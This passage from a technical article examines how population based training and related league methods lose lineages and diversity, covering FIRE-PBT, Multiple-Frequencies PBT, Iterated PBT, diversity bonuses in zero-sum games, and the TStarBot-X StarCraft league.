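Most of the loss comes early. After ten rounds, only about six of the 20 initial agents still have descendants. It takes 35 of the 66 rounds for one of the last two lineages to die out.

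Lasting differences in merit shorten this time. If one member is always the best, its copies are equally good, and the scores contain no noise, its descendants fill the population in about seven rounds. Real populations should fall between the two figures, depending on how much of the difference in scores persists from round to round. In PBT, even differences due to luck can persist, because a copy inherits the weights that a lucky run produced.

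Larger populations keep their lineages for longer. Under the same 20 per cent rule, by chance alone, all members of a population of 10 descend from a single ancestor after about 32 rounds, compared with about 266 rounds for a population of 80. The faster loss of lineages in small populations may partly explain why PBT with 10 members sometimes did worse than random search.

### The family trees of 2017

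Jaderberg and colleagues drew complete family trees for an image-generation population and an Atari population. In each, every final agent descended from a single initial agent. The researchers attribute this partly to greedy copying, and note that the number of original lineages can only fall, because each copy has a single parent.

However, the image-generation run is a poor test of selection. It had 45 members and 200 rounds of copying, one every 5,000 steps over a million training steps. With nine members copying in each round, chance alone would leave a single ancestor after about 149 rounds on average. We should therefore expect one surviving lineage even if all the members had been equally good.

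Jaderberg and colleagues also noticed that large families survived side by side for a long time, which they interpret as PBT exploring several promising solutions before settling on one. Chance can produce a similar pattern, since the last two lineages take about half the total time to merge. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the run with randomly chosen donors and recipients and comparing how quickly the lineages disappear.

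In the image generation tree, nearly every member scored higher than its parent, but in the Atari tree, some perturbed copies scored far lower than their parents, even late in training. These low-scoring copies are likely to be overwritten soon, so a high mutation rate may not add much lasting variety.

### Why PBT is greedy

Selection can also remove a type that would have won later. Suppose setting A raises a network's score by 5 points per round but stops at 50, while setting B adds 2 points per round and stops at 100. Ten members of a population of 20 start with each setting, and the bottom four copy the top four after every round. B loses four members in the first round, four in the second and its last two in the third, although it would have taken the lead after round 25. If the program had waited 30 rounds before its first copy step, it would have compared scores of 50 and 60 and kept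 B.

This result is consistent with evolutionary theory, because the replicator equation also depends only on present payoffs and so predicts that B will lose ground from the start.

The learning rate behaves much like this example. Lowering it usually improves a network's score immediately, but a low rate slows later learning, and good hand-designed schedules keep it high for much of the run. Members with lower learning rates win the early comparisons, their copies get even lower rates, and soon no member has a high one. Doulazmi and colleagues call this hyperparameter collapse. In one of their runs, a simulated humanoid stopped improving after 340 million steps. They mention running on one leg as a typical dead end, since an agent that tries to change its gait falls over and scores worse.

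Perturbation is slow to restore diversity after such a collapse. In the experiments, the initial learning rates span a factor of 100, and each perturbation multiplies a rate by 0.8 or 1.25. If every member ended up with the same rate, each would need about 35 independent perturbations to restore the original spread. Meanwhile, copying would keep removing the new differences.

Doulazmi and colleagues distinguish this from what they call diversity collapse, in which repeated copying leaves too few distinct networks. When they fixed the hyperparameters, PBT could still score lower than a population that never copied. The hyperparameters could not collapse in that test, so the copying itself must have caused the lower scores. However, they infer the loss of diversity from the scores, and counting the surviving lineages would give more direct evidence.

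### Sub-populations and restarts

Dalibard and Jaderberg proposed an early remedy, FIRE-PBT, in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*. It arranges sub-populations in a chain. The last one selects on the current score, as ordinary PBT does. Each of the others selects for weights that improve quickly when trained with the next sub-population's settings.

Extra workers called evaluators measure this improvement. An evaluator copies a member's weights, trains them with the best settings from the next sub-population, and records the scores. The program compares evaluators over stretches of training that begin at similar scores, and rates the one that reaches a higher score as better. If an evaluator significantly outperforms the member whose settings it used, that member copies the evaluator's weights. The method assumes that when two networks have similar scores and settings, the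 one improving faster will finish higher.

Dalibard and Jaderberg tested FIRE-PBT and PBT on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with 50 workers and only the learning rate to tune. They then trained new networks from scratch using the schedules each method found. PBT's schedules gave an average accuracy of 71.7 per cent and FIRE-PBT's gave 76.5, while a hand-designed schedule gave 76.6. FIRE-PBT therefore recovered the accuracy that PBT lost through greediness, but it did not improve on the hand-designed schedule. It also used 18 of its 50 workers as evaluators.

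Multiple-Frequencies PBT, which Doulazmi and colleagues introduced in June 2025, waits longer between copy steps instead of estimating future performance. It divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, with copy steps every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps, respectively. At each copy step, the group's bottom two agents become mutated copies of its top two. Better agents from other groups may replace the agents ranked fifth and sixth.

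When a better agent from a slower group replaces an agent in a faster one, the program copies both its weights and its hyperparameters, since the faster group has probably been greedy. When the better agent comes from a faster group, the program copies only its weights and uses the hyperparameters of the slower group's own best agent, which prevents a collapsed learning rate from spreading to the slower groups.

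The table gives scores after a billion steps, averaged over the middle half of seven runs.

| Simulated robot | Random search | PBT | Multiple-Frequencies PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

The new method also improved results when all hyperparameters were fixed, so it doesn't work only by protecting the learning rate. Removing the exchange between groups made results worse, as did always copying hyperparameters along with weights.

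Groups of eight need a fairly large population, but Chebykin and colleagues designed Iterated PBT, released in November 2025, for a total of eight members. It starts with a copy step after every 1 per cent of the training budget. When progress stalls, it restarts the population and doubles the interval between copy steps. Half the new population starts with the best members' old weights, multiplied by 0.2 and mixed with random noise, and the other half starts with random weights. It also draws half the hyperparameter settings at random and chooses the rest using a statistical model of which starting settings led to good descendants.

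The random networks act as immigrants, like AlphaStar's reset exploiters. They start new lineages, so the number of lineages can rise again, which is impossible in ordinary PBT.

On eight tasks, Iterated PBT did better on average than five earlier versions of PBT with untuned intervals. When Chebykin and colleagues gave each earlier version its best interval for each task, one of them, BG-PBT, did slightly better than Iterated PBT, but the difference was not statistically significant. Iterated PBT still beat the other four with a quarter of the computing. Its performance fell most when the interval stayed constant after each restart, and only moderately when the random weights were left out. Longer intervals therefore seem to have mattered more than new lineages.

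PBT can remain greedy even with a better search for hyperparameters. Several versions replace random perturbation with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next settings. In *To be greedy, or not to be* (2025), Chebykin and colleagues found that these versions tend to be greedier than the others. They also show that the versions' results are guaranteed to approach only those of the greedy schedule, which picks the setting with the largest immediate gain at each step. Earlier papers had claimed that the results approach those of the best possible schedule. Greediness helps on tasks where short-term gains lead to long-term ones and hurts performance on other tasks.

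### Diversity bonuses in games

In games, researchers have tried rewarding new agents for being different. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) adds two diversity bonuses to response oracles, which train each new agent against a mixture of existing agents.

The behaviour bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations or acting unusually in them. The program calculates it using a random, fixed network and a second network that learns to predict the first one's outputs. The second network trains on situations and actions from games between the existing agents, so it predicts poorly for anything unfamiliar. Its prediction error is the bonus.

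The response bonus uses the payoff table, where each agent has a row of results against the opponents. The bonus is the squared distance from the new agent's row to the nearest mixture of existing rows. If the stock contains Rock and Paper and the opponents play all three throws, a second Rock gets a bonus of 0. Scissors gets 4.5, because its row is (−1, 1, 0) and the nearest mixture, half Rock and half Paper, has the row (0.5, −0.5, 0).

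Liu and colleagues also argue that exploitability can undervalue a varied population. Suppose one player's population in Rock-Paper-Scissors contains all three throws and the other's contains only Rock. At the equilibrium of their payoff table, the first player always uses Paper, which loses to Scissors, even though that player could have mixed the three throws evenly, which no opponent could beat on average. They therefore also measure how the population's best possible mixture does against its worst-case opponent, which is the population exploitability of Global PSRO with the sign reversed.

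Their results on an artificial game with both transitive and cyclic parts show how far the two measures can differ. Lower figures are better in both columns, and the second column uses the strongest opponents they tested. The three bonus rows show results for the parallel method with the bonuses added.

| Method | Exploitability of final mixture (× 100) | Loss of best mixture (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
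| Response oracles, one reply at a time | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| Several replies in parallel | 13.2 | 12.5 |
| Response bonus | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| Behaviour bonus | 41.1 | 12.6 |
| Both bonuses | 13.3 | 12.2 |

Training several replies in parallel produced nearly all the improvement, and the two bonuses together reduced the second figure by only 0.3. With the behaviour bonus alone, the population contained a mixture about as good as those in the other populations, but the equilibrium of its own payoff table was a much worse mixture.

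The bonuses looked more useful in other experiments. On a table of results between 888 AlphaStar agents, the method with both bonuses had the lowest exploitability of those tested. In simulated eleven-a-side football, it won about 60 per cent of its matches against the other methods. Liu and colleagues tuned the bonus weights extensively for each experiment.

### Why more diversity can mean a weaker population

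Yao and colleagues criticize earlier diversity measures, most of which are designed to enlarge the gamescape, the set of all result rows that a population can produce by mixing its members. They prove that a larger gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lower population exploitability.

A population can become harder to exploit while its gamescape shrinks, as an example from Rock Paper Scissors shows. Suppose the gamescape is measured against an opponent population that contains only Rock. A population of Rock and Paper can average anything from 0 to 1, but even its least exploitable mixture loses an average of 1/3 of a point per game to Paper or Scissors. If we replace it with a single member that mixes the three throws evenly, the average is always 0, so the gamescape shrinks to a single point, but no opponent can exploit the new population.

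A bonus for unusual results can also reward losing on purpose. For example, a fourth throw that loses to Rock, Paper and Scissors would earn a response bonus of 3 when added to a stock of those three, even though the stock already contains the equilibrium and no addition can improve it.

Yao and colleagues propose measuring the strategies themselves. Their policy hull is the set of all strategies that a player can produce by mixing members of the population. If one population's hull contains another's, its population exploitability can't be higher. Their method, PSD-PSRO, trains each new agent to maximise

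payoff against the opponent's mixture + λ × distance to the nearest strategy in the hull,

where λ sets the strength of the bonus. The distance compares how likely the two strategies are to take each action in each situation, and the program estimates it from sampled games. Two agents with identical results can therefore still count as different. Yao and colleagues report significantly less exploitable strategies than earlier response-oracle methods produced. They also prove that the method has found an equilibrium of the full game once it converges, which the rectified-Nash rule does not guarantee.

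This answers the objection only in part. Adding any agent to a population leaves all the old mixtures available, so population exploitability can't rise. This also holds for ordinary response oracles. The useless fourth throw lies outside the hull and would still earn a bonus under the new measure. Only the payoff term discourages the learner from choosing it, so the balance between payoff and bonus still matters.

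### TStarBot-X

*TStarBot-X* reports a loss of diversity across a whole league. The team rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Zerg against Zerg on one map, with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agents kept getting stronger, but in several repetitions the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, the Zergling Rush or the Roach Push, and the whole league built only a narrow range of units.

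The team suspects that the agents explored too little, and gives several reasons. Its system was so much slower than AlphaStar's that an exploiter period of the original length would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, exploiters that reset to human play could not catch up with a main agent that never reset. Matches between two Zerg players also offer fewer chances to discover new strategies than matches among three races.

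They designed three new kinds of exploiter:

- A specific exploiter starts from one of six networks, each fine-tuned on human games that feature a particular unit or tactic, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers.
- An evolutionary exploiter continues from the earlier version of itself that did best against the main agent. In trials, this could fill the league with strong exploiters that all used similar strategies.
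- An adaptive evolutionary exploiter continues from an earlier version that wins between 20 and 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, choosing the one closest to 50. Only the newest version in each branch qualifies. If there is none, the exploiter restarts from its initial network.

The evolutionary exploiter is greedy in the same way as PBT, since it always builds on the current best. The adaptive rule tends to keep several branches going instead. The team's final league had eight adaptive exploiters, six of which started from the specialised networks.

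They compared this league with the rebuilt AlphaStar league after each had trained for seven days on the same number of processors. On the last day, the exploiters in the new league used a much wider range of units, buildings and upgrades. By relative population performance, the new league as a whole was only slightly stronger, but its main agents were clearly stronger. This suggests that practice against varied opponents helped the main agents. The variety is less surprising, because the specialised networks supplied much of it from the start.

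The team then made two changes to the main agent's training. The first used hand-written rules to steer the agent towards sensible responses in a few critical situations, which helped slightly. The second penalized the agent for straying too far from its version of about 12 hours earlier, which made both the main agents and the league much stronger.

The full run lasted 57 days and produced 583 agents. The final main agent adapted its play to its opponent. It built many Hydralisks against Mutalisks, and more Overseers, which detect hidden units, against burrowing Lurkers. The team presents this as evidence of robustness. However, the hand-written rules included building a Hydralisk Den or a Spire on seeing air units and making Overseers on seeing Lurkers, so the league's variety may not be the cause. Late in the run, the main agents won 35 of 36 games against four human players ranked Master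 or Grandmaster.

A narrow range of units isn't always a fault. The team examined AlphaStar's published games against humans and found that its Zerg agent built only four types of unit against other Zerg players. Few strategies may be strong in that match-up, and selection should remove strategies that no equilibrium uses. To check whether the rebuilt league had lost a strategy it needed, a tester could freeze its main agent and train new exploiters against it, starting from the six specialised networks. If any exploiter won consistently, the league had lost a strategy that its main agent still needed to practise against.
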